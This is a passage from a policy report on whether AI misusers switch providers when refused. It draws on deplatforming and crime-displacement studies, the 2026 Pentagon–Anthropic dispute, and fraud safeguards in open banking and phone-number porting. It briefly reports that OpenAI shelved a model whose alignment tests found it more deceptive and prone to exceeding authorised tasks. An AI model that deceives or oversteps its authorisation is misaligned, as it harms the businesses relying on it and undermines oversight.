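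The least encouraging result comes from Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until February 25. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used browsing data from people paid to let the Nielsen Company track them. It compared 344 Parler users with 652 people who used other fringe sites but spent little or no time on Parler.

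Relative to that comparison group, Parler users' chance of visiting Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 points on phones. Their chance of visiting other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. The researchers found no significant change across all the fringe sites together. The displacement rate in the earlier formula was close to 1.

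This study measured reading as well as posting and covered eleven platforms, so it had a better chance of finding people who moved. But it included few Parler users and could have missed a modest overall fall. Parler's shutdown also came at a time of unusual political unrest, and it closed a whole platform instead of banning particular people.

A ban can also make people more committed to the platform they move to. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) used 15 million Gettr posts and 12 million tweets to compare people on Gettr, another fringe network, who had been banned from Twitter with those who still used both platforms. The two groups posted much the same content, but the banned users were more likely to stay active on Gettr. The AI equivalent would be a banned user who comes to rely on a laxer model, whereas someone who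 has only been refused a request can keep using both models.

### When a crime becomes harder to commit

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because critics of crime prevention often say that offenders will go somewhere else. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 574 checks on whether crime had moved to another place, time, target, method or type of offence.

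The reviewers found signs of displacement in 26% of these checks and the opposite, a spread of benefits to places or crimes the project hadn't targeted, in 27%. When evaluators looked specifically at other places, benefits spread more often than crime did (37% against 23%). Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the amounts. When crime moved in these studies, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

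The 26% is how often evaluators saw any sign of movement, not how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, Guerette (2009) adds that evaluators can miss offenders who move to another police force's area or switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

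Even so, the review is good evidence that displacement isn't automatic. Guerette describes a London street prostitution market where, after road closures and intensive policing, there was little sign that the women had moved to other areas. Many had seen the work as an easy way to make money and gave it up when it stopped being easy. In Sweden, new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no evidence that offenders shifted to other crimes.

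### Why the results differ

Parler's users had close substitutes in Gab and Rumble, which already existed and which anyone could visit the same day. Reddit kept closing copies of r/fatpeoplehate, so its members found no such substitute within Reddit, but some found one on Voat. Guerette expects offenders to prefer places and methods they already know, so displacement should become less likely as alternatives become more distant or unfamiliar. Stricter rules on several platforms at once can also leave fewer good substitutes. Lawfare's review of Tamar Mitts's book *Safe Havens for Hate* reports that extremist groups find it harder to keep official accounts when several platforms tighten their rules together, although they then spread their material through unofficial ones.

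A community also survives a ban better if it can move as a group. r/The_Donald's moderators built a backup site months before Reddit stopped members from posting, and advertised it at the top of the forum. The new site let people reserve their Reddit usernames. Facebook makes such a move difficult by removing the leaders all at once, which leaves nobody to tell followers where to go. Some communities also regroup better than others. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) found in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory who moved from Reddit to Voat were much more likely to rebuild their old network of contacts than members of r/fatpeoplehate were.

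The third influence is how committed the users are. A study republished by HackerNoon examined a campaign to force a harassment forum offline. The forum was disrupted for several weeks, then recovered to about half its former activity. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but only about half of the core members did. Guerette similarly distinguishes career criminals and people paying for an addiction, who tend to look for another opportunity, from opportunists, who often stop.

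### How far AI misuse resembles these cases

Someone who misuses AI loses less by switching providers than a banned community loses by switching platforms. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think activity fell after the Reddit bans partly because Reddit had made the communities easy to find. Political influencers also need to be found, and *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that bans reduced the attention influencers received across the internet as a whole. But someone who wants a chatbot to write a phishing email doesn't need its other users to see it, so they have no following to rebuild when they switch, and the next chatbot works in almost the same way. Even an influence operation keeps its audience when it changes models, because that audience is on social media.

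This makes Parler a better guide than Reddit or Facebook for requests that many models can handle. Its users could each go to Gab without waiting for anyone to organise the move, and most of the lost activity seems to have reappeared elsewhere. An AI provider that blocks users seeking an essay or a simple scam message should expect a large share of those who still want one to get it from another model.

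For harder tasks, switching AI models may be less useful than switching platforms. A post reads the same on Gab as it did on Parler, but a weaker model may write an exploit that doesn't run. Gab and Voat also attracted people partly by having looser rules, whereas another AI provider may refuse the same request. Studies of platform bans can't show how much these differences reduce displacement.

Commitment probably matters for AI misuse too, but the harassment forum's figures may understate how many casual users would move. Casual members of that forum had to put up with weeks of interruptions to stay in touch with people they hardly knew, whereas a student whose chatbot declines to write an essay only has to open another app. Committed users such as fraudsters resemble the offenders Guerette considers most likely to persist, because they want money and will look for another way to get it.

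Activity is also a poor measure of harm when a few people do most of the damage. If an AI company's bans drove away 87% of casual misusers but only half of the small group causing nearly all the harm, the harm would fall by about half.

Crime research suggests one way a strict AI provider could reduce misuse elsewhere. Guerette attributes the spread of a project's benefits partly to offenders who don't know how far the project reaches and overestimate their risk. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses may assume Gemini will refuse too, and a banned user may think AI companies share their lists of banned customers. Either belief would stop some people from trying another provider. The first belief is unlikely to last, though, because anyone can test it by asking a second chatbot.

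## Does the risk of losing customers make providers loosen their rules?

A strict rule can drive some of a provider's customers away and attract others. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without two restrictions, and the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals. Within a few days, many ordinary users left ChatGPT for Claude because of the same dispute.

### What the Pentagon wanted

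American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses".

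Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for this customer. Its policy for the department's work had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy, and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. During the talks it agreed to drop all its remaining restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

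The department didn't want a supplier deciding which lawful military work was acceptable. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official who said there was considerable grey area around both limits, and that it was unworkable to negotiate each use separately or have Claude unexpectedly block a task. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

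Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits and couldn't see how the department used Claude. The government version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't read them, and the monitoring system couldn't intervene. The model could still refuse requests, as it did in 2025 when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the refusals.

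### The refusal and the court cases

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. At least one alternative was ready, because xAI had agreed that month to supply Grok for classified work on the department's terms. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it did not, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

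Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The department made its formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic sued in two courts because the designations rested on two laws.

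On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and called the broad measures against it "illegal and baseless". Officials had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after announcing the ban, which Lin cited as evidence that they didn't really fear sabotage. The ruling left the department free to choose its own AI supplier.

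The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on September 25 in the case about the other designation. It voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that a company could pose a supply-chain risk under that law without meaning any harm. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

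Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. In her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On November 20, Morse argued from the court's record that it would probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

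### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses of OpenAI's models: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. On paper, these limits look stricter than Anthropic's position, but OpenAI had accepted the department's right to use its models for all lawful purposes, and the contract's ban on directing autonomous weapons applied only where law or department policy required human control.

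The difference matters for uses that are legal but that Anthropic would have refused. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records from a data broker and use a model to work out the movements of thousands of Americans. A contract that only restated existing law would allow this, but Anthropic could have objected to it as mass surveillance.

OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic was to notice a breach, even if its contract forbids less. It said that it would run the models in its own cloud environment, keep control of its safety systems, and involve staff with security clearances. None of this shows that the department wanted to do either of the things Anthropic had prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

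### How long it took to replace Claude

On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, a deadline that passed on September 2. On March 17, its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

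Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department expected to finish by the end of September. The work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform, had moved months earlier. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reported that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on October 11 that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations.

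The move took about seven months, even with a direct order from the top of the department. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to describe it as painless, since Michael had driven the dispute and Sankar's company, Palantir, sells the system that had to change models. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, but no published test supports this.

The department will find it much easier to switch next time. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake, because a supplier can refuse a request or fall behind its rivals. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini, on August 31. According to Sankar, people building AI applications on the military's systems now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and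 Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

This is multi-homing by a single very large customer. If OpenAI objected to a particular task, the department could try to give it to Grok, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, without spending months replacing anything. A supplier that refused would then lose some business but might not prevent the task. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported in April that defence start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors.

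### Lost business and government punishment

If the department had bought AI elsewhere, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years, along with any future military sales. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The company has an interest in a high estimate, but even a much lower one would mean most of the loss came from the government's punishment.

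Contractors left for the same reason. Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures, who invests in defence start-ups, said that ten of the firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He attributed this to their strict reading of military contract requirements, so it doesn't show that they preferred a laxer model. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. Hegseth's announcement had suggested a broader ban.

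Anthropic held on to its last two limits despite both kinds of pressure, but by then it had agreed to drop most of the others in negotiations with a customer it wanted to keep. Ordinary bargaining seems to have loosened more of its rules than the threats did. Some of those concessions may have done little harm, since rules written for the general public can be a poor fit for an intelligence agency. But the case shows that a strict provider will make exceptions for a valuable customer.

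The difficulty of replacing Claude may also have encouraged the department to use threats. In February the official quoted by Axios said that any break would require an orderly replacement. If the department could have switched in a week, it would have had less need to consider compelling Anthropic to supply it, so easier switching could have protected Anthropic from coercion. Lin's findings are evidence against this, because if officials mainly wanted to make a public example of the company, they might have punished it however easily they could replace it.

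Coercion also affects other suppliers differently than ordinary competition does. A company that loses one customer over a rule can keep the rule and sell to others. If the government can penalise the company's wider business, keeping the rule costs much more, even if most other customers approve of it. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The risk of punishment could therefore keep several providers' rules loose even if none of them feared losing customers to the others.

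### The users who left ChatGPT

Consumers reacted in the opposite direction. TechCrunch reported in early March that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before, according to Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. The typical daily change over the previous month had been 9%. Sensor Tower also estimated that US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, while downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday.

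A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but the percentage doesn't show how many people left. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, the surge would have removed about four in 2,000, or 0.2% of users. People who delete the app may also keep using the service in a browser or reinstall the app later.

The 295% figure covers a single day, so it doesn't show how long the surge lasted. Claude still led ChatGPT in daily American downloads on March 2, according to Appfigures, another app-tracking company. Even a longer series of download counts wouldn't show how many of these people were still paying for Claude months later, which matters most to the two companies. To replace the military agreement at $100 million a year, Anthropic would have needed about 417,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year.

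The backlash may still have changed OpenAI's rules. On March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the hurried deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new wording for the contract. The new wording barred the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. This closed much of the gap shown by the location-records example.

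OpenAI faced objections from its own staff as well as the loss of customers, and employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. It's therefore impossible to tell how much the uninstalls contributed to OpenAI's decision to tighten its terms. But OpenAI did so within days of losing users, which we wouldn't expect if competition simply pushed providers to weaken their rules.

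Easy switching helped make this protest possible. A ChatGPT user could install Claude in a minute and move a summary of their saved memories soon afterwards. If leaving had taken weeks of work, as it did for the Pentagon, far fewer people would have acted on their disapproval. The protest also depended on the dispute having been in the news for weeks. Most changes to a usage policy get little publicity, and customers can't leave over a weaker rule they haven't heard about.

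### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some of the promises AI companies make about handling the most dangerous capabilities depend on what competitors do. In the 2025 framework described earlier, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, warning that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". The 2026 edition, discussed earlier, also compares the risk from Google's models with that from others already available.

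The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a clause of this kind. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to regulate.

On February 24, 2026, the day of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic went further and replaced the policy. The original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it both considered itself the leader in the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also committed to publishing regular reports on the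 risks of its models.

Explaining the change, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that he didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). This is a company's own account of loosening a safety promise because of its competitors, so it is better evidence of a race than anything in the Pentagon dispute. The stated concern was that a pause would leave the most advanced models to less careful developers. Fear of losing customers may also have mattered, since customers would soon leave a company that stopped improving its models, but it's unclear from Kaplan's explanation how much.

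Anthropic's new condition also weakens as competition grows. A company with a clear lead can delay a model and still be ahead when it resumes. If three or four companies are close together, none may consider itself the leader, and the promise to delay would then bind none of them. Laws that help challengers catch up could therefore make such promises less useful, even if customers never switched because of a safety rule.

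Clauses like these are defensible because a developer that stops alone takes all the losses and may prevent little harm, and an honest conditional promise is worth more than an absolute one that the developer would later break. But each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own. It has to do so just after a rival has released a strong product, when it has the most to gain from deciding that its own requirements are too strict. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment at least lets outsiders check its reasoning.

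### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, having intended to release it in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 28, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

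In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Its rivals were releasing strong models at the time, so competition evidently doesn't override every safety standard. The Hugging Face break-in that summer had given OpenAI an obvious reason to be more careful.

But the decision is a weak test of whether OpenAI would keep a rule that its customers dislike. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to deceive it or exceed its instructions, so OpenAI could have lost customers, as well as caused harm, by releasing a model that did. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would withhold a model for a year because it considered the model too dangerous, even if customers liked it and competitors could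 match it.

### Which rules are most at risk

Competition puts the most pressure on a rule when valuable customers want to use a model in a way the rule forbids, that use is legal, and another capable provider will permit it. All three conditions held for the Pentagon. They don't hold for bans on fraud or on help with biological weapons, because almost no legitimate customer wants to use a model for either. A provider that dropped such a ban would gain little revenue and could face lawsuits and prosecution.

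Customers may still object to how a provider enforces a ban they support. Banks don't want criminals to use Claude, but Anthropic revised its rule on storing prompts after business customers objected to it. This is a clearer example of commercial pressure than the Pentagon dispute, because nobody threatened Anthropic with a government blacklist over data storage. Anthropic kept its ban on misuse but can see less of the activity that might violate it.

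Journalists and users can compare two versions of a provider's published policy, but they can't see the provider make a filter less sensitive or shrink its monitoring team. If competition is weakening enforcement, it may do so mostly in these less visible ways, which let a provider please customers who find the checks a nuisance without alarming those who chose it for its strict rules.

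## How did open banking and phone-number portability handle safety?

Regulators made it easier to switch banks and phone companies, and criminals tried to exploit this in both industries. The safeguards that followed worked well against some kinds of fraud, but most address a different problem from the one a banned AI user poses.

### How open banking works

Open banking lets a customer give another company access to their bank account, to read its data or start a payment from it. People use it to see accounts at several banks in one app, prove their income to a lender, or pay a shop without a card. They keep their existing bank, so open banking helps people use several providers at once more than it helps them switch.

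Suppose a customer in Britain wants to try a budgeting app. The company behind the app must have permission to operate from the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator. The customer picks their bank in the app and agrees to what the company may see. The app then sends a request through an interface the bank must provide, with a digital certificate that proves which company is asking. The bank checks that the request comes from its own customer, usually by opening its own app so they can log in. If the login succeeds, the bank gives the company a digital key to only the data the customer agreed to share. The company never sees the customer's password, and the customer can withdraw access later.

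Payments work much the same way, but the customer's approval covers only one amount and one recipient, so a criminal who intercepted it couldn't redirect the money.

The law also specifies who pays if something goes wrong. When money leaves an account without the customer's authorisation, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. This applies even if another company started the payment, so the customer doesn't need to find out which firm made the mistake. The bank can then recover the money from that company if the company was at fault. The company has to show that its part of the process worked properly, and it must hold insurance or a similar guarantee.

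### The rules in Britain, the EU and the United States

Britain introduced open banking to increase competition. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that only about 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year. In 2017 it ordered nine of the largest banks to build common interfaces and pay for a body, now called Open Banking Limited, to write the technical standards. The interfaces began to open in January 2018.

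The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect the same month. It gave licensed companies access to online payment accounts at banks across the EU and set the refund rules described above. It also required strong customer authentication, a check of at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

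In November 2025, the European Parliament and EU member states reached a provisional deal to replace PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation. The new rules would give customers a dashboard that shows which companies can see their accounts. Payment firms would have to refund customers who lost money to a criminal posing as their bank. Online platforms that left up fraudulent content after someone reported it could owe money to those firms.

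The United States has no working equivalent. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives people a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) didn't finish the detailed rule until October 2024. The rule covers banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other companies, and makes them share 24 months of transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. The largest were due to comply on April 1, 2026, but a federal court suspended the deadlines in October 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. When the first deadline passed, Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) described the rules as "in flux".

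In August, the CFPB sent the White House a proposal to replace its 2024 open banking rule but did not make the text public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The 2024 rule stops banks from charging for access to data. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* says the new one may let them charge after a certain number of free requests. Experts quoted in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) say either the banks or their new competitors will probably sue over the fees.

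High fees would make rival services more expensive without making anyone safer. In the meantime, Americans share their bank data under private agreements between companies, or by giving an app their bank password. Sharing passwords is riskier, and open banking exists partly to make it unnecessary.

### Adoption and fraud

Delesalle and Davey (2026) estimate in *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* that at least one in five UK residents regularly uses open banking, and that it handles more than 40 million payments a month. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, the economist Tania Babina and colleagues compared countries and found that open-banking policies led more financial technology firms to enter the market.

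Delesalle and Davey work for Open Banking Limited, which wants open banking to grow, but their fraud figures are mixed. The figures come from banks that handle over 60% of open-banking payments.

| UK payments, 2025 | Open banking | Wider industry |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent share, by number of payments | 0.017% | 0.043% |
| Fraudulent share, by value | 0.035% | 0.026% |
| Average fraudulent payment | £785 | £266 |

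Fraud is rarer in open banking, but each case costs more. Delesalle and Davey suggest this is because people use open banking for larger payments, such as investments and transfers between their own accounts. The comparison is approximate because the wider figures combine online card purchases with bank transfers and some institutions don't report their fraud.

However, open banking's fraud rates have risen since early 2025. FF News' *Open Banking Fraud Remains Significantly Lower Than Industry Average* reported that in the first half of 2025, open banking had the lower fraud rate by value as well, at 0.020% against 0.027%. The full-year rate was 0.035%, so the second-half rate must have been around 0.05% if people paid similar amounts in each half. The rate by number of payments doubled from 0.012% in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.024% in the first quarter of 2026. At the 2026 rate, 40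 million payments a month would include about 9,600 fraudulent ones, which would cost about £6.5 million at an average loss of £676.

Most of this fraud doesn't depend on open banking. More than two-thirds of the cases in early 2026 were authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending money. A criminal who has persuaded someone to invest in a fake company can usually get them to make an ordinary bank transfer instead.

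The clearest exception is a newer fake-refund scam. The victim gets a message that seems to be from their bank or a well-known shop, reporting a suspicious purchase and offering a refund. They follow a link, choose their bank and approve what looks like an incoming refund but is actually a payment to the criminal, made through a third-party company. The bank's identity check doesn't help, because the real customer completes it. Delesalle and Davey don't say how many cases follow this pattern, and their data can't show how many victims would have lost money some other way.

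Delesalle and Davey also found possible signs of displacement. In some cases, fraud through one third-party company rose at one bank for a while and then seemed to move to another. Criminals may have moved on after the first bank responded, but Delesalle and Davey warn that late reporting could also explain the shift. Some third-party companies had fraud rates well above average, with no obvious pattern by size or product. A licence evidently doesn't guarantee good controls, and some banks have reduced fraud by paying closer attention to the companies that cause the most trouble.

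Fraud across all electronic payments in the European Economic Area totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, according to a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). The 2024 figure was about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. This rate is much lower than the British ones, but the European transactions include very large transfers between businesses. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of the fraud, 24% more than the year before, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. Card fraud rose by 4%, to €1.3 billion.

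These totals don't show whether open banking added to the fraud. According to the report, strong customer authentication remained effective against the frauds that were common when PSD2 came into force, especially card fraud. It helped less against criminals who manipulate the payer, a kind of fraud that is growing.

The refund rules have the same weakness. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, because many had technically authorised the payment.

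Britain dealt with part of this problem in October 2024. Payment firms there must now refund most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. A firm that opens an account for a fraudster can therefore expect to pay half of each victim's refund. This gives it a financial reason to check new customers, even if the victims bank elsewhere.

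### How criminals stole phone numbers

Phone-number portability lets people keep their number when they change phone companies, but the ease of transferring a number itself created an opportunity for crime. Australians moved 2.55 million mobile numbers in 2018–19, mostly within a few hours. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the telecoms regulator, wrote in *Mobile porting fraud* (2020) that a name, an address and a date of birth were enough to transfer a number. The old company had to release the number once the new one asked for it.

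A criminal who had stolen someone's post could therefore move the victim's number to their own SIM card. Banks often send security codes by text message, so the criminal could use them to get into the victim's accounts. The three main network operators reported 2,585 complaints about such transfers in the 15 months to September 2018, or about one for every 1,200 transfers if numbers were moved at the 2018–19 rate. The identity-theft charity IDCARE found that a third of victims lost money, with an average loss of A$11,368 among those who did.

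When thieves stole a phone number, no company was clearly responsible for fixing the harm. ACMA describes the case of Debbie, a small-business owner, which it based on real reports. Thieves transferred her number to another phone company and began taking money from her accounts. She had to freeze them all, so she could not pay her staff. Her bank blamed her old phone company, and the two phone companies blamed each other. The phone industry had at first blamed the whole problem on the banks for relying on text messages.

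In June 2018 the industry wrote voluntary guidance on stronger identity checks. By early 2020, companies with about 97% of mobile services had adopted these checks or promised to. The companies with the other 3% still put everyone at risk, because a criminal could move a customer's number to one of them even if the customer had never dealt with it. ACMA pointed out that these companies stood to gain a little business, since each thief had to buy a service from them, such as a A$10 prepaid SIM. Paul Fletcher, the communications minister, warned that companies without safeguards would be "a magnet for fraudsters", according to the International Institute of Communications' *Australia acts on mobile number fraud*.

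### What Australia's identity checks achieved

Since April 30, 2020, every Australian mobile company has had to verify the identity of anyone asking to transfer a number to it before making the transfer. ACMA's *Explanatory Statement to the Telecommunications (Mobile Number Pre-Porting Additional Identity Verification)* (2020) lists the permitted methods. The simplest is to text a code to the number and wait for an immediate reply, which a thief without the phone can't send. The company can also use biometric data, such as a fingerprint, or check in some other way that the person has the phone with them. Someone who has lost their phone can show identity documents. A company that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to A$250,000.

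Fraudulent phone-number transfers fell sharply. ACMA's *Telcos warned for failing to protect customers against identity theft* (2021) said that they had stopped at some companies and dropped by more than 90% at others. ACMA's *Explanatory Statement to the Telecommunications Service Provider (Customer Identity Authentication) Determination 2022* (2022) said that cases reported by the major companies had fallen by about 95%. It also cited figures from the competition regulator showing that reported losses from these transfers fell by about half in 2020.

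The 95% figure comes from confidential company data, so outsiders can't check it. Losses may have fallen less than cases partly because the rule wasn't in force for the first four months of 2020. Many companies had also introduced the checks before they had to, and the published figures don't separate the effect of the checks from that of making them compulsory. Even so, a fall this large soon after a specific change is good evidence that the checks worked.

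Criminals could also use a SIM swap, in which they persuade the victim's own phone company to move the number to a new SIM card. The 2020 rule didn't apply to SIM swaps because the number stayed with the same company. ACMA found that SIM swaps made up more than 80% of mobile number fraud between January and May 2021.

This may reflect displacement, but it could also happen without any criminal changing method. If criminals had been stealing 100 numbers a year through transfers and 25 through SIM swaps, a 95% cut in transfer thefts would leave five, and SIM swaps would make up 25 of the remaining 30 thefts, or 83%. However, ACMA had some data suggesting that harm from weak identity checks had increased, so some criminals may well have switched. It extended the checks to SIM swaps and other risky account changes from June 2022.

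Scammers were still stealing phone numbers in early 2025, when they exploited a weakness in the systems of a company called SpinTel, obtained its verification codes and took ten customers' numbers. The customers reported losing more than A$45,000, and SpinTel paid a penalty of A$59,400, according to ACMA's *Compliance net tightens on mobile number fraud* (2026). SpinTel argued that it had followed a process, which criminals had compromised. ACMA rejected this argument in its *SpinTel Final investigation report* (2026) because the rule requires a process that actually confirms who is asking.

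Larger companies have failed too. ACMA's *Southern Phone penalised $2.5m for anti-scam breaches* (2025) described the case as the third that year in which scammers had exploited a company's transfer process. Telstra paid A$277,200 after its staff skipped required checks in 15 SIM swaps (ACMA, *Telstra pays $277K after consumer fraud losses*). Authentication stops thieves only if companies do it every time, and these cases came to light because a regulator was looking for them.

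In November 2023, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted its own rules, which require mobile companies to authenticate customers securely before moving a number to another SIM card or another company. The companies must also tell customers at once about any such request and offer them a free lock that blocks transfers. When a number moves between companies, the company losing the customer does the check, whereas in Australia the company gaining the customer does it. The old company knows the customer better, but it also has a commercial reason to make leaving difficult. The Commission postponed the July 2024 compliance date, so the rules don't allow a before-and-after comparison like Australia's.

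### What kept moving both easy and safe

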